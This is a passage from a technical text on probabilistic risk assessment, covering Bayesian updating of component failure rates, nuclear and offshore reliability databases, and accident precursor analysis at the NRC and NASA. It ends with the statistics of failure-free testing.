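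Lauridsen and colleagues also cite an early exercise on system reliability in which the error range each team gave for its own result was much narrower than the spread between teams. A decision-maker who sees only one analysis is therefore likely to think the risk is better known than it is.

### What the number means

Critics of QRA argue that nobody can calculate realistic probabilities for very rare events. Apostolakis replies that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone analyses it, and that officials make better decisions with an estimate that independent experts have reviewed. In this view, QRA's main product is an understanding of how a system can fail.

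Two of his examples support this. Engineers had used failure modes and effects analysis on the shuttle's auxiliary power units and placed 106 scenarios on a list of critical items. A QRA then showed that 20 scenarios made up 99% of the risk, and two of those 20 were not on the list. At an incinerator for chemical weapons in Tooele, Utah, analysts found that vapour could build up and ignite in an airlock leading to the furnace. Engineers added a vent while the plant was still under construction.

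Apostolakis accepts that the models handle software, safety culture and design errors poorly or not at all. He therefore wants decisions to be risk-informed, with traditional requirements such as redundancy and wide safety margins staying largely in force whatever the calculated risk. Alexander, a computer scientist at the University of York, objects that defences like this one depend on telling a good QRA from a bad one, which is itself a "black art". The ammonia exercise gives this objection some weight, because a reviewer who had received only one of the reports could not easily have known that another competent team had reached a very different figure.

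Youngblood and Dezfuli also support PRA, but have two further reasons for not taking an estimate below a limit at face value. One is that analysts often build a model to show that a system is safe enough, and put less effort into refining it once the answer is good enough. They may also rely on equipment that would only just cope. When the US nuclear regulator told all plants to search for weaknesses in 1988, it did not require them to meet a target for the frequency of core damage, but most reported figures comfortably better than the target they believed it had in mind. The plants may have been that safe, but one would also expect this pattern if analysts knew which answer they needed.

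The other reason is that a model contains only known scenarios. Youngblood and Dezfuli regard a PRA result as a rough upper bound on the reliability of the mature system, after early faults have come to light. Engineers sometimes treat the result as the mature system's actual risk, which the pair call "a hope, rather than an insight". The system would reach the bound only if engineers removed the unknown faults without creating new ones, the model represented the remaining faults correctly, and every component performed as well as the analysts assumed.

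The two positions differ mainly in emphasis. Apostolakis writes that analysts perform QRAs to understand and rank failures, "not to produce a set of numbers". An official who has to enforce a numerical limit still needs a number, and the ammonia exercise suggests that analysts are better at ranking accidents than at estimating their frequency. The estimate for the two-train system is weak evidence that the system meets its limit, because it is below the limit by a factor of only 1.7, and competent teams with the same facts often differed by a factor of ten or more.

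The model is more useful for choosing between designs, because many of its errors affect both designs alike. In eight of the nine combinations of p and beta in the table, halving the common-cause share reduces the risk more than adding a third identical train. The operator can act on that comparison without knowing the true accident frequency.

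## Failure records and Bayesian updating

The estimate for the two-train protection system is based on an assumed rate of one failure per 100 demands on each train. After some years of operation, the plant's own records provide evidence about that rate, but rarely enough to estimate it by themselves. Analysts therefore start with a probability distribution drawn from similar equipment (the prior) and use Bayes' theorem to revise it with the plant's failure records. This is called Bayesian updating, and the revised distribution is called the posterior.

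### From the log to a count

Suppose staff test each train once a month. After 100 months they have made 200 demands, and the log contains six reports of trouble:

- a pump did not start;
- a valve opened only halfway;
- a pump started but cut out after a minute;
- a pump vibrated more than usual;
- a technician pressed the wrong button and had to repeat the test;
- a mechanic found a worn seal in a pump during maintenance.

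Which of these reports are failures depends on what a train has to do in the risk model, which here is to start automatically and deliver enough water for an hour. The first three reports are failures. The vibrating pump delivered its water, so it was an anomaly and isn't counted. The wrong button isn't counted either, because nobody has to press it in an emergency. The worn seal is doubtful, because the pump might not have lasted an hour. The analyst leaves it out and records three failures in 200 demands.

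The analyst also has to choose the right measure of exposure. Failures to start depend on the number of demands, while failures during a run depend on the hours of running. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021) reports the two separately for US nuclear plants. The average emergency diesel generator fails to start 2.2 times in 1,000 demands. Once running, it fails at a rate of 3.3 per 1,000 hours in the first hour and 1.2 per 1,000 hours after that. A generator that has to run for a whole day therefore has about a 3% chance of failing. Most of those failures come after the first hour, and an analyst who counted only failed starts would miss more than nine-tenths of them.

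### The two standard updates

For failures per demand, analysts usually describe the unknown probability p with a beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b), and its density is proportional to

pᵃ⁻¹ (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

The probability of k failures in n demands is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Bayes' theorem multiplies this expression by the Beta(a, b) prior, so the exponents add and the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). In effect, a is the number of earlier failures and b is the number of earlier successes, and the analyst adds the new ones. Statisticians call the beta prior conjugate because the posterior has the same form.

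The gamma distribution plays the same role for failures over time. A failure rate with a Gamma(a, b) prior has a mean of a/b, and after k failures in a time T the posterior is Gamma(a + k, b + T). The controllers of the gas tank described earlier had failed five times in 50 years of combined service, which suggests a Gamma(5, 50) prior with a mean of 0.1 per year. If the operator's own controller then fails once in four years, the posterior is Gamma(6, 54) and the mean rises to 0.11 per year. The operator's record alone would have given 0.25, but the posterior mean stays close to the prior mean because the prior represents 50 years of service and the operator's record adds only four.

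Both updates assume that p or the failure rate stays constant. This assumption is false for a pump that is wearing out, and the pump's early successes make it look more reliable than it now is.

### The two-train system after 200 demands

The analyst gives p a Beta(0.5, 49.5) prior, which has the original mean of 0.01 and carries the weight of 50 demands. After three failures in 200 demands, the distribution becomes Beta(3.5, 246.5), with a mean of 3.5/250 = 0.014. The estimate moves four-fifths of the way from the prior mean to the observed failure rate of 0.015 because the 200 demands carry four times the weight of the prior.

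With the new mean in the same formula as before, and 5% of failures still common-cause, the system's failure probability is

0.95² × 0.014² + 0.05 × 0.014 = 8.8 × 10⁻⁴

At 0.1 demands a year, the accident frequency rises from 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ a year.

This is slightly too low. The trains have the same design and the same maintenance, so whatever p really is, it applies to both. If it is higher than 0.014, both trains are worse at once, and high values of p raise p² by more than low values reduce it. Suppose p were equally likely to be 0.004 or 0.024. Its average would be 0.014, but the average of p² would be 0.000296, not 0.000196. For the posterior, the average of p² is

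(3.5 × 4.5) / (250 × 251) = 0.00025

which brings the accident frequency to 9.3 × 10⁻⁵ a year. A Monte Carlo simulation gives the same result if it draws one value of p for both trains in each run. If it draws a separate value for each train, it gives the lower figure.

The estimate is still just within the limit of 10⁻⁴. The system exceeds the limit if p is above about 0.0156, and the probability of that has risen from about 21% under the prior to about 35% now.

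Whether the system passes now depends on how the analyst classifies one log entry, the worn seal. If the analyst counts it as a fourth failure, the mean of p becomes 0.018 and the accident frequency 1.26 × 10⁻⁴, which is over the limit. If the analyst instead decides that the half-open valve let enough water through, two failures remain and the frequency is 6.3 × 10⁻⁵.

The plant's records also barely change the estimate of the most important input, the share of failures that have a common cause. Common causes still account for about three-quarters of the system's failure probability, but if one failure in twenty has a common cause, a record of three failures will probably contain none. The plant therefore has to take that share from the pooled records of many plants.

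### Pooling similar equipment

Pooling gives analysts more failures to count, but they must decide how alike the components are. Ma and colleagues had records of 1,755 air-operated valves, which received 165,942 demands between 2006 and 2020. The valves failed to open 50 times and to close 27 times.

For failures to open, they treated all the valves as one population. They started with the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which adds only half a failure and half a success to the data. The updated distribution was Beta(50.5, 166,000), with a mean of 3.0 failures per 10,000 demands and a 90% range from 2.4 to 3.8.

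The estimate for failures to close used empirical Bayes, which lets the probability differ from plant to plant and fits the distribution to the spread between plants. The mean was 1.9 per 10,000, with a 90% range from 0.02 to 6.6. Much of that range reflects differences between plants, which more industry-wide data would not remove.

The choice of prior determines how much a plant's own data can change its estimate. Suppose a plant's valves have failed to close twice in 500 demands. The empirical Bayes prior has the weight of about 3,400 demands, so these data raise the plant's estimate from 1.9 to 6.8 failures per 10,000 demands. Treating the industry's record as a single population would have given the prior the weight of 166,000 demands, and the estimate would have risen only from 1.7 to 1.8. A plant with unusually poor valves would then have looked average for decades. Ma and colleagues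 advise users to check that an industry prior is consistent with the plant's data before combining them.

Pooling doesn't help much with failures that hardly ever happen. The 2021 estimates for large internal leaks in valves are each set at 2% of the rate for small leaks, with no failure counts of their own. When the estimate for small leaks in motor-operated valves fell by 52% from the previous edition, the estimate for large leaks also fell by 52%. That may be reasonable, but it rests on an assumption about how small leaks relate to large ones.

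### The nuclear and offshore collections

The US nuclear industry has the best-documented public estimates. Plants report equipment failures to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, review and recode the reports, remove suspect counts of demands and running hours, and calculate industry averages. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses these averages in its own risk models, partly to check the analyses that plant operators submit. Anyone can read the estimates, but only members of the industry body and the regulator's staff can search the underlying reports.

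The latest edition, known as the 2020 update, generally covers 2006 to 2020. Earlier editions added years to a record that started in 1998. Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates* explains that the laboratory switched to the most recent 15 years because performance had continued to improve. Ma (2025), in *System Study*, used newer data, up to 2024, to examine emergency power at 93 reactors.

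The failure-to-start estimate for engine-driven pumps, which stand idle until needed, fell by 65% between editions, from 2.17 to 0.76 failures per 1,000 demands. The previous edition recorded 26 failures in 17,988 demands, and the new one recorded 13 in 17,773. Better performance explains only part of the drop. Failures per demand fell by about half, and the rest of the drop came from the statistics, because the old estimate was well above what simple pooling would have given.

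Oil and gas companies began a similar collection, OREDA (Offshore and Onshore Reliability Data), in 1981. According to OREDA, members choose which equipment to cover in each three-year phase, then collect and check the records from their own installations. A project manager checks the data again and adds them to an anonymous database. *Offshore & onshore REliability DAta (OREDA)* (Clavé, 2022) reports that the database covered about 18,500 units above water and 3,000 on the seabed. MarineLink's *OREDA Goes Digital* reported more than 41,000 failure records from over 292 installations when the collection went online.

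According to OREDA's *Standards & publications*, the sixth and latest public handbook appeared in 2015, and an online service, OREDA@Cloud, has since replaced it. Engineers who still use the handbook are relying on data from 2000 to 2009, and some of its figures for equipment above water had already appeared in the 2009 edition (OREDA, 2015).

OREDA also helped to create ISO 14224, an international standard for recording equipment failures. Companies can pool their data on pumps only if they agree on which parts belong to the pump and which to its motor. Anonymity persuades competitors to share data, but it also prevents users from seeing which company ran a pump and asking how that company maintained it.

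### When the counting changes

Of about 300 component estimates in the 2020 update, 20 rose by at least half and 60 fell by at least half. Ma and colleagues trace the seven largest increases to changes in how they selected the data or to probable errors in the previous edition, so these increases do not necessarily mean that equipment is ageing.

The estimated failure rate for one group of service-water pumps rose by a factor of 28, from 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The earlier database search, which used the wrong category of failure for standby pumps, found two failures in 17 million hours, while the corrected search found 100 in 26 million. For one type of engine-driven compressor, the previous edition reported no failures in 1,735 running hours, but a repeat search found 19 failures.

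The estimated probability of failure to close changed even more for safety valves on the reactor coolant system. These valves have to open if the pressure gets too high and then close again so that the reactor does not lose its coolant. The previous estimate was based on one failure in 2,907 tests and real demands combined. For the new edition, the analysts excluded tests because real demands better represent how installed valves perform. The new data had two failures in four demands, and the estimate rose from 0.05% to 4.1%.

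Real demands are relevant but rare, and the more plentiful tests may be easier than an emergency. In this case, excluding tests changed the estimate eightyfold, far more than either estimate's own uncertainty range would have suggested.

### Missing reports and changed conditions

Unreported failures make equipment look more reliable than it is. If the staff of the two-train plant had fixed one failed valve without logging it, the true count would be four failures and the accident frequency would be 1.26 × 10⁻⁴, the same as if the analyst had counted the worn seal. Overcounting demands has a similar effect. If the analyst took the 200 demands from the test schedule but the staff had skipped 40 of the tests, the true record would be three failures in 160 demands and the frequency would be 1.15 × 10⁻⁴, also over the limit.

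Reviewers can find some of these errors by comparing the failure log with repair orders and purchases of spare parts. Staff at a central database have fewer records to compare. They can question an odd entry, but they have nothing to check when a plant doesn't report a failure.

Old records can also mislead when equipment or its surroundings change. Ma and colleagues found that 34 of 49 types of initiating event had become at least 10% less frequent since the previous edition, but six had become at least 10% more frequent. Losses of outside power due to weather rose from 6.0 to 7.2 per 1,000 reactor-years of operation. With only ten such events in each period, the increase could be chance, but an analyst who assumed that everything was improving would have missed it. Using a shorter record makes the data more current but leaves fewer failures from which to estimate a rate.

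New technology has no long failure record. Liu and Ma (2026), in work for the US nuclear regulator, list obtaining robust reliability estimates for digital control components among the challenges plants face in adopting them.

These difficulties support the earlier warning that failure data are not constants of nature, since a pump's failure probability depends on who designed, installed, tested and repaired it. Youngblood and Dezfuli write that an analyst who borrows a figure implicitly claims that the engineering standards for the new component will be at least as strict as those behind the data. That claim can be wrong if maintenance lapses or the new component works in conditions its designers did not foresee. Youngblood and Dezfuli add that US nuclear plants and NASA's crewed spacecraft must be able to tolerate certain failures, however reliable the individual parts appear.

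A safety case should therefore state where a borrowed figure came from and what the operator will do to justify using it. If the pumps behind the data were tested monthly and overhauled yearly, an operator who plans neither should not use the figure. The operator may later use its own records to support longer or shorter test intervals, but at the outset its only basis for setting them is the practices that produced the data.

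### Priors that still matter after the data

With enough data, the choice of prior makes little difference, but safety systems seldom provide enough. The coolant safety valves failed to close in two of their four real demands, yet the estimated failure probability is only 4.1%, because the prior had the weight of about 56 demands and a mean below 1%. With the Jeffreys prior, the same data would have given 50%. The estimates differ because the first prior relies on outside knowledge about such valves, while the Jeffreys prior uses almost none.

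Youngblood and Dezfuli describe the usual practice of the early 1980s as choosing a vague prior, updating it and accepting the result. They object that even a vague prior affects the posterior when data are sparse. The Jeffreys prior, for example, adds half a failure to the observed count, which barely changes an estimate based on 50 failures but supplies the entire failure count for a component that has never failed.

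Idaho National Laboratory used to give some components deliberately wide prior distributions so that plants could easily update them with their own data. It dropped the practice because the wide distributions made the calculated frequency of core damage excessively uncertain. An analyst who narrows a prior for this reason should have evidence that the failure probability is better known, because narrowing it without such evidence understates the uncertainty.

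Robust Bayesian analysis deals with the problem by using a set of priors instead of one. The analyst collects the priors that are reasonably consistent with what is known, updates each with the same data and checks whether all the posteriors lead to the same decision. For the two-train system, the set might contain the original prior, the Jeffreys prior for someone who distrusts outside data, and Beta(5, 495) for someone with long records of similar trains. The table gives the average number of accidents per 100,000 years, which must not exceed 10.

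| Prior for p | Weight in demands | 3 failures in 200 demands | 30 failures in 2,000 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 12.2 | 9.8 |
| Beta(0.5, 49.5) | 50 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| Beta(5, 495) | 500 | 7.0 | 8.8 |

After 200 demands, whether the system passes depends on which prior is used. After 2,000 demands with the same proportion of failures, the system is just inside the limit under all three priors. At 24 tests a year, though, the plant would need 83 years to accumulate that many demands.

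Many statisticians would object that the analyst does have a prior, or something close enough to one, and should use it. Youngblood and Dezfuli reply that when the uncertainty is large, nobody can justify one exact distribution, and the decision-maker ought to know whether the choice of distribution matters. They concede that in robust analysis nobody knows how to weight the distributions in the set, so the analyst can't calculate a single expected value for a decision or for collecting more data, and can only say how good or bad each might be.

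Choosing the set of priors is also a judgement. An analyst who considers the records of similar trains relevant would leave out the Jeffreys prior, and the system passes after 200 demands under both of the remaining priors. The disagreement is then about whether those other trains had the same design, duty and maintenance as these, which engineers can investigate.

Sometimes the operator can change the system so that it meets the limit under every prior. If different crews service the two trains and this halves the share of common-cause failures to 2.5%, the three priors give 8.0, 5.9 and 4.3 accidents per 100,000 years after the first 200 demands. All three rates are within the limit, so the operator does not have to wait 83 years to find out which prior was right.

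## Anomalies and near misses

The two-train plant's log includes an entry about a pump that vibrated more than usual. The analyst did not count this as a failure, but the cause of the vibration might stop the pump next time. An event whose cause could produce an accident under other circumstances is called an accident precursor. The US nuclear regulator studies precursors by calculating how close each one came to an accident. NASA looks for the physical process behind the event and considers what else that process could cause.

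### Putting an event into the risk model

In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Two years later, another valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators misread the symptoms, and part of the core melted. The National Academies' *Understanding Accident Precursors* points out that earlier cases such as Davis-Besse are obvious precursors only in hindsight. Before the Three Mile Island accident, few engineers would have believed that operators could fail to recognise a stuck-open valve.

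The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, as the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) recounts. A review committee had recommended that the regulator analyse real events with the methods of the Reactor Safety Study. Under the current procedure, described in NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), plants report certain events to the regulator, and staff at Idaho National Laboratory use a list of criteria to discard about 85% of the reports. NRC's analysts then examine the rest, changing the plant's risk model where necessary to match what happened.

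The two-train plant can illustrate the two forms of the calculation. If the reactor overheats and both trains work, the analyst treats the overheating as certain, because it happened, but gives the trains their usual chance of failing. With the original failure rate of one in 100, the conditional probability of an accident was 5.9 × 10⁻⁴.

Now suppose the reactor never overheats, but a test reveals that one pump has been dead for a month. The reactor overheats 0.1 times a year, and for that month only the other train could have cooled it:

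0.1 × 1/12 × 0.01 ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁵

Almost all of this is an increase over the normal monthly risk of about 5 × 10⁻⁶. The result assumes that the cause of the pump failure could not also affect the other train.

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* defines an event at a nuclear plant as a precursor if the conditional probability of damage to the reactor core, or the increase in that probability, is at least one in a million (10⁻⁶). A precursor is "important" at 10⁻⁴ or above and "significant" at 10⁻³ or above. NRC reports significant precursors to Congress.

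The lowest cut-off can be higher for initiating events, so that routine shutdowns do not fill the list. When a transformer caught fire at the Waterford plant in 2024, the analyst calculated a conditional probability of 6 × 10⁻⁶. This was below the plant's cut-off of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, so the fire was not listed.

### The storm at Duane Arnold

On 10 August 2020, winds of more than 100 miles per hour struck the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa and damaged all six of its outside power sources. The reactor shut down automatically, and two emergency diesel generators powered the safety systems. Debris clogged a strainer in the cooling water for one generator, but operators bypassed the strainer and both generators kept running. Outside power returned after about 25 hours.

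In *Final ASP Analysis*, Hunter (2021) treated the loss of power as certain and asked what could have gone wrong next. The existing model did not fit the event well, so Hunter changed it in several places. Hunter added the possibility that operators would bypass a clogged strainer, with a one-in-1,000 chance that they would fail. Hunter also tripled the model's failure rates for the portable pumps and generators that the plant kept for emergencies, because early data suggested that portable generators fail to start three to ten times as often as installed ones.

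The conditional probability of core damage was 8 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 1,250. About 35% of it came from a single sequence in which both generators fail, two cooling systems that inject water at high pressure fail, and nobody restores power within 30 minutes. Without the portable equipment, the total would have been about ten times higher.

The calculation is useful to the plant because it identifies what kept the storm from causing an accident, but the exact figure is less reliable. NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* gives a preliminary figure of 1 × 10⁻³, which is the cut-off for a significant precursor. The final figure is just below the cut-off and depends on debatable choices, such as whether the model should require the plant to regain power within 72 hours. Given how far teams disagreed in the ammonia exercise, the difference between the two figures means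 very little.

### Counting precursors

In 2024, the NRC received 165 event reports and found nine precursors among them. A tenth precursor, a failed diesel generator at Waterford, came from an inspection finding and had no event report. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began.

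The overall rate shows no statistically significant trend within that decade. Precursors involving failed diesel generators have become more common, with 16 in the last three years, equal to the highest three-year total on record. This increase isn't statistically significant either.

Hunter concludes that the plants' management of risk and the regulator's oversight are both working. The counts are consistent with that, but they are a poor measure of total risk. Two events, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the risk that analysts calculated for all 74 events, so a year with one bad storm can carry more risk than a year with ten failed generators.

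The counts have nevertheless influenced policy. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, reports that the yearly number of precursors has fallen by about 60% in 25 years. NRC staff used this decline, along with fewer emergency shutdowns and fewer serious inspection findings, to justify less inspection. In March 2026 the commission adopted the plan, which, together with related changes, cuts baseline inspection hours by 38% (NRC, *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, 2026).

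A falling count of precursors suggests that plants are safer only if the search stays equally thorough. Inspectors found one of the ten precursors in 2024 without any report from the plant, so fewer inspections could lower the count even if plants became no safer. NRC's search already has gaps because plants do not usually have to report the failure of one train in a system with several, so analysts can miss two such failures that overlapped.

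The method also depends on the risk model. An analyst can calculate how far an event progressed along a scenario in the model, and can add details that the event revealed, as Hunter did with the strainers. If the event points to a scenario that nobody has imagined, the calculation may understate the risk.

### Finding the mechanism

NASA adapted the NRC's method to look for risks that a risk model leaves out or underestimates. Groen, Stamatelatos and colleagues (2010) explain in *An Accident Precursor Analysis Process Tailored for NASA Space Systems* that risk models often rely on historical or generic failure statistics, whereas anomalies are evidence of the failure mechanisms at work in the system itself. A mismatch between the two is an early sign that the model underestimates a risk.

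*Development of NASA's Accident Precursor Analysis Process* (Maggio, Groen and colleagues) describes a trial of the process on the space shuttle. In three sessions between 2007 and 2009, engineers and risk analysts reviewed more than 150 anomalies with a facilitator, much as a HAZOP team reviews a design.

A team applying their procedure to the vibrating pump would first look for the mechanism, and might find that the mounting bolts work loose as the pump warms up. It would then define a "failure condition of concern", such as a shaft so far out of line that the pump stops. Finally, it would rate how likely the loose bolts are to lead to that condition, and how likely the condition is to cause severe harm.

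The team then asks where else the mechanism could act and whether it could be worse, a step NASA calls generalisation. The other train's pump has the same bolts, so both trains could fail together. A test lasts a few minutes, but in an emergency the pump has to run for an hour, which gives the bolts more time to loosen. The vibration was harmless, but it raises doubts about the common-cause share, the most important number in the plant's risk model.

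The team can choose to take no further action, watch for a trend, or ask analysts to add the scenario to the risk model. In the first shuttle session, one anomaly led to a scenario that analysts had earlier left out of the model as too improbable. The team recommended that the analysts reconsider leaving it out.

How well a team can generalise from an anomaly depends on how well it has diagnosed the cause. For some shuttle anomalies, the records did not identify a mechanism, so the team could only speculate about where else it might act. Waiting for a full investigation would help, but the same mechanism could cause an accident in the meantime. The trial improved the procedure and produced plausible warnings, but nobody could compare those warnings with a complete list of the shuttle's faults, so the trial can't establish how many accidents the method would prevent.

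### Surprise as a filter

No organisation can give every anomaly this much attention, but investigating only those that look dangerous can miss serious problems. At the Davis-Besse plant, air filters in the containment building kept clogging. This seemed to deserve little attention because clogged filters do not threaten the core. In 2002, workers discovered that leaking coolant had corroded the steel head of the reactor vessel, and the clogged filters had been an early sign. NRC estimated that the corrosion and other defects at the plant increased the probability of core damage by 6 × 10⁻³. The event is the most recent significant precursor in NRC's 2024 list.

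Youngblood and Duffey (2015), in *Learning from Trending, Precursor Analysis, and System Failures*, use the filters to argue that apparent risk is an unreliable guide, because the analyst judges risk with the existing model and an anomaly matters most when that model is wrong. They suggest also asking how surprising the anomaly is. If the model gave it a very low probability, the model is probably wrong, and it may be important to find out how.

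Bayes' theorem shows how strong this evidence can be. Suppose the plant's engineers are 99% sure that the pump is properly mounted. A properly mounted pump would vibrate this much in one test out of 10,000, and a badly mounted one in one test out of five. After a single test with heavy vibration, the probability of a bad mounting is

(0.01 × 0.2) / (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.0001) = 0.95

The engineers should go from 99% sure that the mounting is good to 95% sure that it is bad, even though the pump worked. A calculation of how close the test came to an accident would have given roughly zero.

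The vibration is evidence against the mounting because a bad mounting makes it 2,000 times more likely. A lightning strike during the test would also be rare, but it would not be evidence against the mounting, because no plausible fault makes lightning more likely.

Surprise does not replace the risk calculation either. Existing reactor theory could explain how a violent storm cut the power at Duane Arnold, yet the event came closer to core damage than almost any other of its decade. Youngblood and Duffey propose surprise as an additional filter, and the two cases suggest that a plant needs both the filter and the calculation.

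### When anomalies become normal

People stop being surprised by an anomaly once they have seen it often enough. Before the shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, engineers had found that hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings sealing the booster rockets' joints on earlier flights. The design did not allow for any erosion, but the shuttle returned safely each time, and managers came to treat some erosion as acceptable. On *Challenger*'s last flight, a joint failed and seven astronauts died.

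The shuttle's external tank was also not supposed to shed foam that could hit the vehicle. It repeatedly did, and the programme came to regard the damage mainly as a maintenance problem. In January 2003 a piece of foam broke open the edge of *Columbia*'s left wing during launch. Hot gas entered the wing as the shuttle returned to Earth, and another seven astronauts died.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for this process, in which people gradually accept departures from the design because nothing bad has happened yet. The mistake is partly logical. A series of safe flights with eroded seals shows that erosion doesn't always destroy the shuttle, but not that the seals work as their designers intended. The erosion itself is evidence that they don't.

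NASA's precursor teams adopted a rule against this reasoning. They may cite operating experience to show that something can happen, but never to show that it will not. To rate an outcome as unlikely, they need at least two types of evidence. Maggio and colleagues report that in a few cases participants tried to argue that a failure was unlikely to do severe harm because nobody had written a hazard analysis for it. But the analysis could equally have been missing because nobody had recognized the danger. NASA later changed the role of hazard analyses in the ratings.

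The team faced a harder case in the last session. NASA had introduced inspection and repair of the heat shield in orbit after the loss of *Columbia*, so the team assigned many heat shield anomalies to "observation and trending", although it had sent similar ones to the risk modellers a year earlier. That may have been reasonable, since a crew that can find and repair damage is safer. But the team was giving credit to a remedy that was not yet fully proven, and Maggio and colleagues left open how much credit such remedies deserve. Continued observation at least meant that someone would notice if the damage got worse.

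### A simulation of learning from precursors

Youngblood and Duffey simulated a series of rocket launches to estimate how useful precursor analysis might be. The rocket begins with 15 hidden faults. Five each have a 5% chance of causing a failure on any launch, five each have a 1% chance, and five each have a 0.1% chance. The first launch therefore has about a 27% chance of failure.

In one version, engineers remove a fault only after it has caused a failure. In another, each fault can also produce a precursor, which is ten times as likely as the failure, and engineers remove the fault after either event. Youngblood and Duffey ran each version 20 times, averaged the results and fitted a curve to each. With n as the number of launches, the curves for the probability of failure are:

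- failures only: 0.284 × e^(−n/21.4) + 0.021
- failures and precursors: 0.266 × e^(−n/3.3) + 0.0046

At launch 10, the failure probability is about 20% on the first curve and about 2% on the second. It falls to 5% after about 49 launches on the first curve and after about six on the second.

The gap comes mainly from the five worst faults. If engineers fix a fault only after it causes a failure, each of these five has a 63% chance (0.95⁹) of remaining after the first nine launches. If they also act on precursors, a fault that produces a failure or a precursor on about half of all launches has almost no chance of lasting that long. About one fault in eleven still causes a failure before it produces any precursor.

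The simulation assumes that precursors are frequent and that engineers always notice them, diagnose them correctly and remove the fault without creating a new one. The table gives the failure probability at launch 10 when some of these assumptions change. The figures come from a direct calculation with the same 15 faults, so they differ slightly from the fitted curves.

| What engineers correct | Failure probability at launch 10 |
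|---|---|
| Failures only | 19% |
| Failures and every precursor | 2% |
| Failures and one precursor in five | 10% |
| Failures and every precursor, but the five worst faults produce none | 17% |

The failure probability at launch 10 is about half its original value if only one precursor in five is corrected, or if all are corrected but precursors are only twice as likely as failures. Precursor analysis is therefore still valuable under much less generous assumptions, unless the worst faults give no warning.

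The simulation cannot show which of these assumptions fits a real rocket. Youngblood and Duffey acknowledge that they chose the inputs for illustration, and that nobody can quantify the benefit for a particular system without making assumptions about its unknown faults. They also plotted the results next to records of oil spills, train derailments, near collisions of aircraft and other events. They warn against reading too much into the similarity between the trends, because many processes of improvement produce a curve that falls quickly and then levels off.

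A more serious omission is that the simulation includes only precursors that indicate a real fault. In practice, engineers also spend time on anomalies that don't, and the simulation doesn't count that time.

### Too many anomalies to investigate

Four shuttle flights in 2005 and 2006 produced 125 documented anomalies, and one of NASA's three-day sessions covered only about half of them. The advice to "investigate whatever surprises you" is arguably no help to an organisation with hundreds of odd events and few experts. Youngblood and Duffey concede that there is no satisfactory theory for identifying precursors in a large volume of data.

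Screening rules can reduce the reviewers' workload. NASA's teams learned to discard a failure if the remaining redundancy could cope with it, provided that it had no potential common cause, did not affect other equipment and could not damage nearby hardware. They also discarded faults in instruments that nobody used for control, warnings or decisions during flight. By the last session, such rules screened out 70% of the anomalies, and the team reviewed about twice as many as in the first. But the rules work only if someone has understood the event. A reviewer who saw a clogged filter at Davis-Besse with a spare beside it might have discarded the problem without asking what was clogging the filters.

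A better defence is to define normal behaviour before operation begins. Youngblood and Duffey describe a launch vehicle designed to have little or no vibration in flight. If a flight produces a significant amount, engineers should re-examine the design, even if the vehicle reached orbit. For the two-train plant, the safety case could state how much each pump may vibrate, how often a filter should need changing and how much water may leak past a closed valve. A reading outside its range would require a review of the part of the case that relied on that range. Staff would no longer have to decide after the event, under pressure to keep running, whether the reading was abnormal.

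The operator can choose the ranges to keep the number of investigations manageable. Suppose staff take 50 readings in each of 24 tests a year, or 1,200 in all. If healthy equipment exceeds its limits 1% of the time, there will be 12 false alarms, which may be too many to investigate properly. Limits that healthy equipment exceeds 0.1% of the time would produce about one. Wider limits also miss more real faults, so the operator should keep the tightest ones for equipment whose failure would matter most.

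This approach can't catch an anomaly in something that nobody measures. Designers may also set a range wrongly, so the operator must be able to change it. But managers may then widen the range each time a reading exceeds it, as the shuttle programme in effect did with the O-rings. The safety case can guard against this by requiring engineers, before anyone changes the range, to identify the mechanism behind the reading and show how far it could progress.

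## Tests and failure-free operation

Failure records and anomalies help only after something has gone wrong. If a new system passes all its tests, its builder has to work out how much that proves.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose a chemical plant installs a program that shuts the process down when the pressure rises too fast. If the program fails with probability p on each demand, its chance of getting through n independent demands without a failure is

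(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If a program fails with probability p on each demand, its chance of passing all n tests is about 5% when p is 3/n, and lower when p is higher. Statisticians therefore call 3/n the 95% upper confidence bound on p after n tests without a failure. The plant needs about 3,000 such tests to show at this confidence level that the program fails less than once in 1,000 demands. A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/n. The 95% describes how hard the test is to pass, not the probability that the program is good enough, which also depends on what the engineers knew beforehand.

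Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra tests. For 99% confidence in the same claim, *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives a figure of 4,602 failure-free demands. But showing that the failure probability is ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Showing this takes three billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one system or 340 years for a thousand copies running day and night.

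### What the bound assumes

The tester has to draw the tests from the operational profile, which is the conditions the system meets in use and how often it meets each. Suppose a sensor line is blocked during one real demand in 100, and the program always fails in that case. If no test includes a blocked line, the tester could run 3,000 tests without a failure and infer a failure probability below 0.1% when the true figure is at least 1%.

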